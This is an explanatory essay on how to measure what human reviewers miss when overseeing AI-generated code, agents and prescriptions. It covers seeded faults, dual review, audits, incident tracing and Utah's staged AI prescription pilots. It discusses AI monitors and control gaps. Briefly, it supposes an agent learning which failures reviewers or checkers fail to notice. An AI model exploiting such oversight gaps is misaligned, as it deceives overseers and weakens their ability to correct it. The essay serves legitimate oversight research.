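Even while people are still reviewing changes, a low rejection rate may not distinguish a good runbook from a bad one. Suppose each runbook makes 200 changes, 1% of the good one's changes and 10% of the bad one's are faulty, and reviewers also reject 3% of sound changes for reasons of taste. If reviewers catch 90% of faults, they will reject about 8 of the good runbook's changes and 23 of the bad one's. If they catch 10%, they will reject about 6 and 7, which are too close for any threshold to separate the two runbooks reliably.

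The requirement of no incidents is weak for a different reason, because incidents are rare. A runbook that causes them in 1% of its changes, five times Meta's average, has a 37% chance of making 100 changes without one. It would take about 1,500 changes without an incident to show with 95% confidence that a runbook is no worse than average. A frequently used runbook could reach that number in 60 days, since Meta lets some release up to 2,000 changes a day, but a runbook for an unusual task might take years.

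Sixty days is also a short time to find faults that appear only under particular conditions. Microsoft's update would have had no faults on record after 60 days. If the conditions for a fault arise at random about once every 120 days, a change that has been live for the full 60 days has about a 39% chance of having shown it. Most changes in the window have been live for less time, so the average chance is about 21% for a runbook that releases changes at a steady pace.

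Once a runbook qualifies, its record becomes less informative. People no longer review the changes that RADAR releases, so they can hardly reject them. If Meta counts those changes in the rejection rate, the rate will fall towards zero however bad the changes are, which would make it easier for the runbook to keep qualifying. The rate covers only the last 60 days, so the human reviews that qualified the runbook will eventually drop out of it.

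A change can still be rejected during the waiting period before release, but only if somebody reads it then. People also still review the changes that RADAR turns down. Meta learns from those reviews about the riskier part of a runbook's output, but any fault that gets past the filters is in the changes that RADAR accepted.

Reverts and incidents are stronger evidence than rejections because they depend on what the code did in live use. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. But somebody has to notice the problem and trace it to the right change, which may become harder when nobody has read the code. Adams and colleagues point out that review also spreads knowledge of the code among engineers. They think Meta currently loses little of that knowledge, because the changes RADAR handles aren't the kind people usually review, but that it may lose more as automation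 expands.

A clean record also applies only to the program that produced it. Meta can replace the language model that carries out a runbook without changing the runbook's instructions, and the record of the previous 60 days would then cover changes made by a different model. Reviewers who were still reading the runbook's changes might notice a new kind of mistake within days, but without them the first evidence of it may be an incident.

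Meta could keep the rejection rate meaningful by still sending people a random share of the changes that RADAR would otherwise release. Reviewing 2% of the 331,720 changes would have meant about 6,600 reviews, or roughly 1,100 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewers would still find only the faults they can recognise, so Meta would also need to know what share of faults they catch before it could estimate the fault rate from the number of rejections.

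## How to measure what operators miss

To calculate a fault rate from the number of interventions, a company needs to know the share of faults its operators catch, which it can't get from an intervention log. The four main ways to estimate that share are to plant known faults, have two people review the same components independently, inspect a random sample of the components nobody stopped, or trace later failures to their source.

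AI companies have published little of this kind. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research has planted failures to test AI monitors made by Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable published test of the people who review what such monitors flag. Anthropic's planted-command experiment measured how hired testers answered approval prompts, which is a different job from reviewing flags.

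### Planting known faults

A *seeded fault* is an error that a company plants to see whether operators catch it. The company collects faults of the kind it worries about, mixes them at random among ordinary components, and counts how many the operators stop. If they stop 6 of 40, the estimated catch rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 29%. If operators never stop sound components, two recorded interventions would imply about 7 to 28 faulty components. If the company planted 400 faults and operators caught 60, the interval would narrow to about 12% to 19%.

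The company also has to check the ordinary components that reviewers stopped during the test, which gives the false-stop rate.

Where the company plants a fault determines what the test measures. A fault placed on a reviewer's screen tests whether the reviewer notices it and acts. A fault hidden in the generating program's output also tests whether anyone looks there. Pistillo and colleagues propose scattering flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, across all of a company's AI agent activity and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. They estimate that dedicated human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of agent activity at the leading companies, so the two tests could give very different results. Reviewers might catch 90% of the faults on their screens but almost none of those the monitors failed to flag.

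### What airports have learned from fake threats

Airports have the most experience with seeded faults. In *threat image projection*, or TIP, a computer adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fake. If it was, the fake disappears and the screener inspects the bag again. At many airports, EU rules require screeners with low scores to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

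*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether these scores predict how well screeners catch real threats. It analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better TIP scores were more likely to catch the real items. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another, so the new result is useful support for the method.

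A single screener's score needs a lot of data, since some fake threats are much easier to spot than others. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake threats per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. This held only if screeners caught fewer than 90% of the fakes on average. When scores have consequences for individuals, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. The standard formula for lengthening a test is

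r₂ = k r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

where r₁ is the current reliability and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 takes about 170 fake threats per person, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. A company that only wants the average catch rate of a whole team can pool its reviewers' results and needs far fewer per person.

Airports also show how such a programme can fail administratively. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some American airports had not reported TIP results over fiscal years 2009 to 2014, although the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required them to. GAO blamed incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. The missing data limited the TSA's ability to improve training. The TSA also judged the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable, and GAO's *Aviation Security* notes that the agency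 had identified deficiencies in its covert testing process in 2015.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

A catch rate for planted faults applies to real faults only if the two are about equally hard to catch. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated the realism of 600 X-ray images with artificially inserted threats. They judged 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the threat looked badly placed, for example by seeming to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because no attacker would hide it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

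Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fake threats on average, but Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that they would probably catch a smaller share of real ones. They still consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners, so an airport can use them to decide whom to retrain. A company that wants to estimate a fault rate needs more than such scores, because the calculation requires the actual catch rate.

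Companies can make planted faults more realistic by reusing real ones that once reached live use. They should also run every planted fault through the automated tests and discard any that the tests catch, since operators never see such faults in ordinary work. Even then, nobody can be sure that the mix of faults is realistic. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and acknowledges in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that nobody knows how these errors compare with those in real papers.

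A company must also decide what counts as catching a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed people supervising AI agents through 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. In one task, they had to notice that the refund logic was wrong, correct it and verify the new version. Some people saw evidence of the defect but still didn't fix it. The paper reports that people resolved 27.8% of defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They could have improved through practice or because they increasingly expected to find defects. A company that scores noticing and fixing separately can tell which one its operators need help with.

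### Planting faults safely

TIP is safe because it changes only the picture, just as Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of a prompt. A software company can similarly show a reviewer a faulty code change that the system blocks from merging even if the reviewer approves it.

Operators' misses are harder to measure for control policies, because operators judge a policy partly by what the machine does. The plant shouldn't overheat a real extruder to test whether the operator notices, but it could replay a recorded production run or use *shadow deployment*, in which a new version receives live inputs and proposes settings while the old version stays in control. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested upgrades to a simulated robot and found that shadow deployment revealed 40% of the regressions that isolated testing had missed. It therefore gives operators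 more realistic behaviour to judge than isolated testing does. The plant shouldn't let a planted fault take control and rely on rollback to remove it, because rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of cases where the robot's behaviour drifted after an upgrade.

Even a harmless fake fault carries some danger. An operator busy with a fake problem on one line may miss a real one on another, and an operator who has just seen several fakes may take a real alarm for a test. TIP deals with both problems by immediately notifying the screener that the threat was fake and making them look at the real bag again. A factory could do the same.

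### How planting changes what people expect

Planting faults raises their frequency, and people catch a larger share of targets when targets are more common. Airports want this effect. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bag images contained a fake threat, far more than the share of passengers carrying bombs. The immediate feedback is also meant to keep screeners motivated.

Planting faults to measure operators' catch rate also raises that rate. The operator who followed the ideal stopping rule caught 13% of faults when 0.5% of components were faulty and both kinds of error were weighted equally. If the company plants enough faults to bring the total to about 3.5%, an operator following the same rule would catch nearly 40%. The higher rate lasts only while the planting continues, so a company that ran a test for one month and then stopped would overestimate its operators'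 catch rate for the rest of the year.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a related effect in an AI reviewer. A Claude model reviewing AI-drafted company financial statements checked more of them when the researchers truthfully told it that the error rate was higher. This isn't evidence about people, but companies that use AI reviewers should also measure those reviewers' catch rates at a realistic fault rate.

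Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate real detection because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Keeping the test secret could reduce this effect, but staff may resent it. The airport's approach is a reasonable compromise, since screeners know that TIP monitors them but don't know which bags contain a fake.

### Comparing two independent reviewers

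Comparing what two reviewers found can show how much they both missed, without anyone planting a fault. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, trace the method's use in software inspection to work by Eick and colleagues in 1992.

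Suppose Ana and Ben review the same components without talking to each other. Ana finds 20 faults, Ben finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. Ben therefore found 6 of Ana's 20 faults, or 30%. If Ben catches 30% of all faults, Ben's 15 must come from a total of 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50. In general,

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and m is the number on both lists. Together the two found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different faults, so 21 remain that both missed. By the same reasoning, Ana's catch rate is 6 ÷ 15, or 40%.

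A common correction for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, gives a total of 47 instead of 50. Its standard error is about 10, so the true total could plausibly be from 29, the number of faults already found, to about 67.

The bigger difficulty is that the formula assumes independence. Suppose the components contain 30 further faults that neither Ana nor Ben knows enough to recognise. Their lists and the estimate of 50 stay the same, but the true total is 80. Together they have missed 51 faults instead of 21, and Ana's catch rate is 25% instead of 40%.

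The estimate will be too low if the same faults are hard for both reviewers, even if there are no faults that both always miss. Suppose there are 100 faults, half of them obvious and half subtle, and each reviewer catches 60% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer finds 35 faults on average, and about 18.5 of these are found by both, because both lists consist mostly of obvious faults. The formula then gives a total of about 66 instead of 100.

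Litvak's test shows that shared blind spots can remain even when several reviewers' results are combined. The best AI system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Another similar reviewer would probably not have helped much. People may find it hard to notice a missing safety check in a code change for the same reason, since there is no faulty line to see.

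Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If Ana and Ben describe the same fault in different words and nobody matches the two descriptions, the overlap looks too small and the total too large. False alarms also inflate the total. Takamatsu and colleagues note that if one list is complete and correct, but only 80% of the entries on the other are real, the formula overestimates the total by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. The estimate is also too high if one reviewer looks for security problems and the other for slow code, because they will rarely find the same faults.

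*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate models that relax some of these assumptions by allowing some faults to be harder to find, some reviewers to be better, or both. These models need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. No model can count faults that no reviewer can see. Choosing reviewers with different information, such as a programmer and a customer-support engineer, probably helps more than choosing a better formula.

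### Auditing what nobody stopped

In medical research, *verification bias* arises when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than people who test negative. A company has the same problem if it investigates every component its operators stopped and none of those they accepted.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied people are typical of their groups, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400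 with normal ones, so the scan detected only about 67 of 117, or 57%.

The real numbers can be surprising too. Doctors have traditionally offered a prostate biopsy to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA exceeds a threshold of 4. One large trial also took biopsies from men below it. *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer* reports that about 15% of those with a normal physical examination had cancer, which biopsies of men above the threshold could not have shown.

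For machine-made components, the remedy is to inspect a random sample of the accepted ones thoroughly. In the hypothetical plant with 1,000 components, operators stopped 30 faulty ones and accepted 951 components. Suppose engineers inspect a random 100 of those 951 and find two faults. They would then estimate about 19 faults among all the accepted components and a catch rate of 30 ÷ (30 + 19), or 61%, close to the true 60%.

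That result is partly luck. The estimate would have been 76% if the engineers had found one fault and 44% if they had found four. They had about a one in nine chance of finding none and concluding that the operators catch everything. With two faults, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 31% to 93%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example, where finding one missed cancer instead of two raised the corrected figure from 77% to 87%.

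An audit also depends on the auditors finding every fault in the components they inspect. They should therefore have more time than the operator had, and preferably different evidence, such as a laboratory test of the plastic. If they only look at the screen the operator saw, they will miss many of the same faults.

Unlike seeding, an audit finds real faults that the company can then fix. For example, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, assuming that an AI flagged 60% of the payment errors it could in principle detect. Reviewing only the flagged cases met the error target in 17 jurisdictions, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that number to 25.

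### Tracing failures back to the operator

Some missed faults are discovered later, when a component fails. Investigators can then identify the component from the deployment records, reconstruct what was on the operator's screen at the time, and check whether the fault was visible and whether there was time to act. This requires good records. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, recommend being able to reconstruct which sources an agent used, which tools it ran, and which decisions it left to people.

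Tracing a mistake can reveal a fault in the information reviewers rely on, as it did after a small failure in November 2026. Volunteers were pruning the enormous computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had produced with Claude. One of the researchers who later wrote about the episode removed eight pieces of the proof that seemed to be unused, and the project stopped building. Three minutes after the merge, a second change restored six of them. Takamatsu and colleagues traced the mistake to a text search that had missed a use of one piece because its name came after a dot. No reviewer, however careful, could have seen the fault from the search results alone. The researchers therefore built an index from the compiled files as a better source of information.

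Tracing can also measure noticing a problem separately from acting on it. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. A catch rate would count this incident as a success because it doesn't include the time taken to respond.

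Failures are a poor basis for estimating the catch rate, since many missed faults never come to light. The hypothetical plant's operators caught 30 faults and missed 20, so their true catch rate is 60%. If only 5 of the missed faults have caused trouble so far, managers know of 30 catches and 5 misses, which gives an apparent rate of 86%. The apparent rate will fall as more faults appear, but it may take years to get near 60%.

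Doctors face the same difficulty when they use follow-up instead of a biopsy to confirm that a patient was healthy. *Does It Make Sense to Perform Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Men with Normal PSA* relied on two years of follow-up for 49.3% of its patients. The paper describes this as more convincing than a biopsy, which can miss 30–40% of cancers, but follow-up was not extended because a longer wait would have picked up new cancers. Likewise, a control policy that fails after two years may have been sound until someone changed the raw material, and in that case the operator who accepted it missed nothing.

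Hindsight also makes a small dip in pressure look like an obvious warning. Investigators can test how obvious it was by showing the same screen to other operators, mixed in with screens from uneventful shifts. If most of them also miss the dip, retraining the original operator is unlikely to help.

### Cost and speed

| Method | When the result arrives | Main cost | Most likely error in the catch rate |
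|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults | days to months | making realistic faults and keeping them out of live use | too high, because planted faults are easier to spot |
| Two reviewers | when both have finished | a second review of every component in the sample | too high, because both overlook the same faults |
| Random audit | days to weeks | thorough inspection of many sound components | very uncertain, because the audit finds few misses |
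| Incident tracing | weeks to years | investigation, and the harm already done | too high, because many misses never come to light |

Seeding usually takes the least staff time to produce a first estimate. At ten minutes per review, 40 planted faults take less than seven hours, while a second review of 500 components takes about 83. An audit of 100 components at an hour each takes 100 hours. Audits also take longer as components improve. Engineers must inspect about 500 accepted components to find ten misses if 2% are faulty, and about 5,000 if 0.2% are. The number of planted faults a company needs doesn't depend on how rare real faults are.

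Seeding faults is slow when operators see few components. If seeded faults make up 3% of what operators see, a plant needs about 1,300 components to seed 40 faults. That would take about six months at the higher estimate of Liveline's output, 49 components a week, and five years at the lower estimate of five a week. A small plant would do better to test its operators in a separate session with recorded runs, although they would know they were being tested.

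The methods are more useful together because their errors have different causes. If operators catch 90% of planted faults but an audit suggests they catch 40% of real ones, the planted faults are probably too easy. The company can then use the faults from the audit in its next test.

### Using the reviewer's success rate

Burugupalli and colleagues say that companies should validate human review as part of the workflow, like any other control. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends regularly measuring how many seeded faults reviewers catch without help, and comparing their override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. That standard is too strict over short periods. If one output in 200 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 78% chance of finding nothing to override in 50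 outputs.

Chatrath and colleagues built the reviewer's success rate into the decision about whether to deploy an AI system. In their model, the AI handles some cases alone and sends the rest to a person, so that

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the AI handles alone, a is the share of those it gets right, and h is the share of the remaining cases that people get right. Suppose the AI handles 60% of cases alone and gets 85% of them right. If people get 90% of the rest right, overall reliability is 87%, and if they get 60% right, it is 75%. To reach a target of 80%, people must get at least 72.5% right. A company can work out this minimum before deployment and then test whether its reviewers meet it. The test should use the cases the AI would actually send them, which are likely to be harder than average.

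In their clinical study, Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that reviewers were right 90% of the time, then recalculated the results with other rates. Lowering the assumed rate to 80% raised the share of cases that people had to review from 53% to 76%, averaged across all the systems and reliability targets they tried. For GPT-5.4 at the 76% reliability target, the share rose from 39.2% to 68.8%. A hospital that overestimated its reviewers' accuracy by ten percentage points would therefore send them far too few cases.

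## Which roles operators can perform well

A hospital whose reviewers are right less often than it assumed can send them more cases, train them better, or change what it asks them to do. Changing the task deserves more attention than it gets, because catch rates in the experiments varied widely between tasks. Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands, but volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused most bad requests when a fuller prompt showed them each action's history and consequence.

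### Five roles and the machinery they need

An operator can judge plans and limits before a program generates any components, decide a few cases that software escalates, audit a random sample of components, diagnose a fault after an alarm, or run the recovery. None of these roles requires constant watching, which people do badly, but each depends on supporting systems.

| Role | Machinery it needs | What happens if the machinery fails |
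|---|---|---|
| Judging plans and limits | software that enforces the limits | components exceed limits that everyone assumes they obey |
| Deciding escalated cases | an independent automated checker that selects the cases | dangerous cases go live without a person seeing them |
| Auditing samples | staged release, complete logs and random selection | a repeated fault reaches most users before anyone finds it |
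| Diagnosing after an alarm | alarms, logs and independent sensor readings | the fault continues, or the operator repairs the wrong thing |
| Running recovery | an automatic fallback and a tested rollback | no other safeguard remains |

Operators know best what a component is for, and they can use that knowledge when judging a plan. That may be why Claude Code users reject plans much more often than permission prompts, although the share of bad plans they catch is unknown. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five software practitioners and found that their effort was shifting towards planning. One, a chief technology officer, estimated that two-thirds of the time now goes into refining the specification, and that reviewing a generated change by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. The officer also warned that a language model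 will implement a weak specification that an experienced engineer would object to, so a mistake in the plan goes straight into the code.

Escalation spares people the routine cases, which helps if each decision uses up some of their attention. In the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. They cite a Singaporean government framework that calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything outside limits the user has set.

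An agent's recent errors might be another good reason to escalate. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) compared models that predict an agent's errors with and without a record of its earlier ones. The record improved predictions in 78 coding sessions containing 52 errors, and did so slightly in a larger set of test runs. An operator who has just corrected an agent therefore has some reason to check its next few steps. Yan, Roze and colleagues also developed a method for deciding when a person should take control, but they tested it only in simulation and assumed that the supervisor sees each error promptly.

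An audit usually comes too late to stop the first faulty component, but it can reveal that the generating program keeps making the same mistake. Staged release limits the harm in the meantime. In the robot simulation by Qin and colleagues, installing every upgrade directly raised the rate of unsafe activations to 60% by the sixth round. Staged checks kept the rate at zero but lowered task success from 72.9% to 67.4%. The software ran these checks without a human reviewer, so the result supports staged release more than it supports human auditing.

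People can diagnose faults well once an alarm has alerted them. Students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues diagnosed faults much more reliably without an aid than with one that gave a wrong diagnosis, so it would make sense to show operators the alarm and the raw readings before any automated explanation. Diagnosis is much harder in a large system, as Microsoft's engineers found in November 2026. Stolze and Strässle's interviewees disagreed about how much of the code a person must understand, and one thought engineers only needed to be able to reconstruct the system's behaviour from logs and diagrams when necessary.

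Operators can handle recovery well when automation has already made the system safe and they have time to think. Liveline's operators can switch a line to the PID controller and investigate afterwards. Without such a fallback, an operator has to work out what is wrong while acting on it, possibly with skills they haven't used for months. Fallbacks also need testing, since rollback failed in about a fifth of the cases where the simulated robot's behaviour drifted after an upgrade.

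No experiment has compared all five roles. The evidence that operators perform well is strongest for diagnosing problems after a clear alarm and for deciding escalated cases when given the relevant facts. It is weakest for judging plans, which people are willing to do but may not do well.

### Attempts to make reviewers more careful

Researchers have tested several remedies for companies that cannot change the operator's role or want people to do it better. The results have been mixed.

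In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students using an automated aid made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in the flight simulation by Mosier and colleagues, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Professionals may already feel responsible, which would leave less room for improvement. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also tested accountability, in two groups of people. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, found surprisingly little research on accountability in work with modern technology.

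Adding a second person seems to help less than one might expect. Skitka's NASA report includes a study that compared two-person crews with people working alone and tested the effects of training and of prompts to verify an automated aid's instructions. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) reported that crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events the aid hadn't announced and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions, but not to miss fewer events.

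Letting people experience failures during training is more promising. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 people used a diagnostic aid in a simulated control room. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was too small to estimate reliably how many wrong approvals such training prevents. In the later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen an early failure followed fewer wrong diagnoses, which suggests the benefit could be large. Neither experiment shows whether the benefit would last for months.

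People can also record their own judgment before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with help from an AI. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, and they found the AI less useful. Answering first did not take them longer overall. It may reduce deference without improving judgment. That helps only if the AI's errors are common or serious enough to outweigh the good advice people reject.

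Deliberate friction makes approval slower or more effortful. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 online participants who made decisions about food with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or request it. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who received the suggestion with a simple explanation. However, the designs that reduced overreliance most also received the lowest ratings, so a company that chooses its review tools by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

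### The dispute over wearing reviewers down

Such remedies assume that a reviewer's ability stays intact. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. A person who approves an agent's work all day gets tired, loses track of what the agent is doing, and stops practising the task, which makes them less able to recognise a bad result.

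Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewer fatigue can also make the AI system worse. Companies often use human approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour outputs that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even harder. An agent might also learn which failures its reviewers are unlikely to notice.

Some of the strongest evidence for lasting skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies in Poland before and after four centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In procedures without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

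This evidence, like much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, concerns people who use AI for their own tasks. Nobody seems to have measured how the same reviewers' catch rates change over several months of supervising agents. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but that could be temporary tiredness. It is plausible that overseeing AI makes people worse at it, but the evidence doesn't establish this.

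Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include friction, scheduled breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and planted errors that trigger a break or retraining when a reviewer misses them. They also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the output. They acknowledge that tracking how long reviewers take and how often they disagree is a form of workplace surveillance. They propose these measures as a package but did not test it.

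The opposing view is that automated checks should replace most human review. In July 2026 the software author Robert C. Martin announced that he would not read any code written by agents. He relied instead on many kinds of automated checks, including mutation testing, which plants bugs in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Seemann (2026) notes in *Releasing AI-generated software* that Martin has since retreated from part of this approach. Seemann defends the general idea, arguing that people who read code have always missed bugs, so a fully automated process only has to make fewer mistakes than the human one.

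Anthropic's experiment supports this argument, since its classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands and the testers caught very few of those it missed. A company could spend a lot on breaks and rotation for those testers and still gain little from their reviews. Automated checks can also cover every change, which no human team could do at the volume Meta now produces.

The weakness of this position is that tests can be missing, which Seemann calls the most common mistake in test-driven development, where programmers write tests before code. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees described AI-written code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another could no longer change parts of a system because nobody could trace how those parts had developed. All five interviewees used or wanted more automated checks to some degree, but they rejected fully autonomous development.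 Automated approval can also become a training signal, and the generating program may then learn what the checker misses instead of what the reviewer misses.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgment, and Stolze and Strässle's practitioners want people to judge architecture and long-term maintenance. They disagree mainly about whether human review is worth the investment needed to keep it effective. A company can partly settle this by planting faults that its automated checks miss and counting how many reviewers catch. Protecting reviewers' skill is worthwhile if they catch a useful share, but if they catch almost none, the company should give them different information or a different role.

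### Utah's staged pilot for AI prescriptions

Utah's pilot of AI-written acne prescriptions moves people from one role to another as evidence accumulates. Nolla Health, which runs the pilot, announced state approval on 5 October 2026. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI then produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription.

*Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. In the first, which lasts at least four weeks, two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which lasts at least eight weeks, the AI prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the final stage, physicians review a random 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case that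 involves a side effect or an escalation.

If the reviewing physicians find no errors, the upper-bound formula gives the highest error rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence. The last row assumes 1,000 prescriptions a month because Nolla has not announced a volume.

| Clean record | Cases reviewed | Upper bound if physicians catch every error | Upper bound if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
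| First stage | 100 | 3% | 5% |
| First two stages together | 500 | 0.6% | 1% |
| One month of the final stage | 100 | 3% | 5% |

Even with perfect reviewers, finding no errors in the first stage therefore can't rule out an error rate of one in 33 prescriptions. That may be acceptable, because physicians can still stop errors at that stage and the treatment is fairly low-risk. The second stage provides much stronger evidence, but some patients may already have used a wrong prescription by the time a physician reads it.

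The AI can move on without a clean record, but it must reach 95% agreement with physicians, cause no serious adverse events, and receive the state's written approval. An AI that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time has about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 patients. If the same target applied to the next 400, its chance would be less than 2%.

Agreement may also overstate accuracy, because the physicians are reviewing a prescription the AI has already written. Asking them to choose a treatment first would give a more independent comparison. The requirement for no serious adverse events adds little evidence about rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 had such an event, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing none in 500 patients. In the first stage, the physicians' interventions also help prevent such events, so a good record partly reflects their work.

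In the final stage, a fault can persist for some time. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and physicians caught 60% of the errors they saw, a monthly sample of 100 would have about a 45% chance of revealing at least one error. The extra review of side effects should find harmful errors sooner, but it would not help detect treatments that are merely ineffective. The sample is still valuable because it continues after the AI has earned more autonomy, whereas Meta's trusted runbooks can lose most of their human review.

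Utah had already approved a similar scheme for Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew drugs in that class on its own. Finding no errors in those 250 would put the error rate for that class below about 1.2%. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a good record with blood-pressure drugs is weak evidence about antidepressants.

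In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot. The board wanted the pilot suspended immediately, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such schemes make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that reported incidents posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients.

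The objection is strongest for one-off errors, most of which a 10% sample will miss. But reviewing every case may be no better if physicians stop reading carefully after the first few hundred. They could protect patients better by reviewing a random sample with enough time for each case, and returning to full review when errors appear or the AI changes, than by quickly approving thousands of cases.

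### Who takes the blame

Operators can be held legally responsible for a role that is impossible to perform well. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex automated system fails, blame falls on the nearest person, even if they had little control over its behaviour. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

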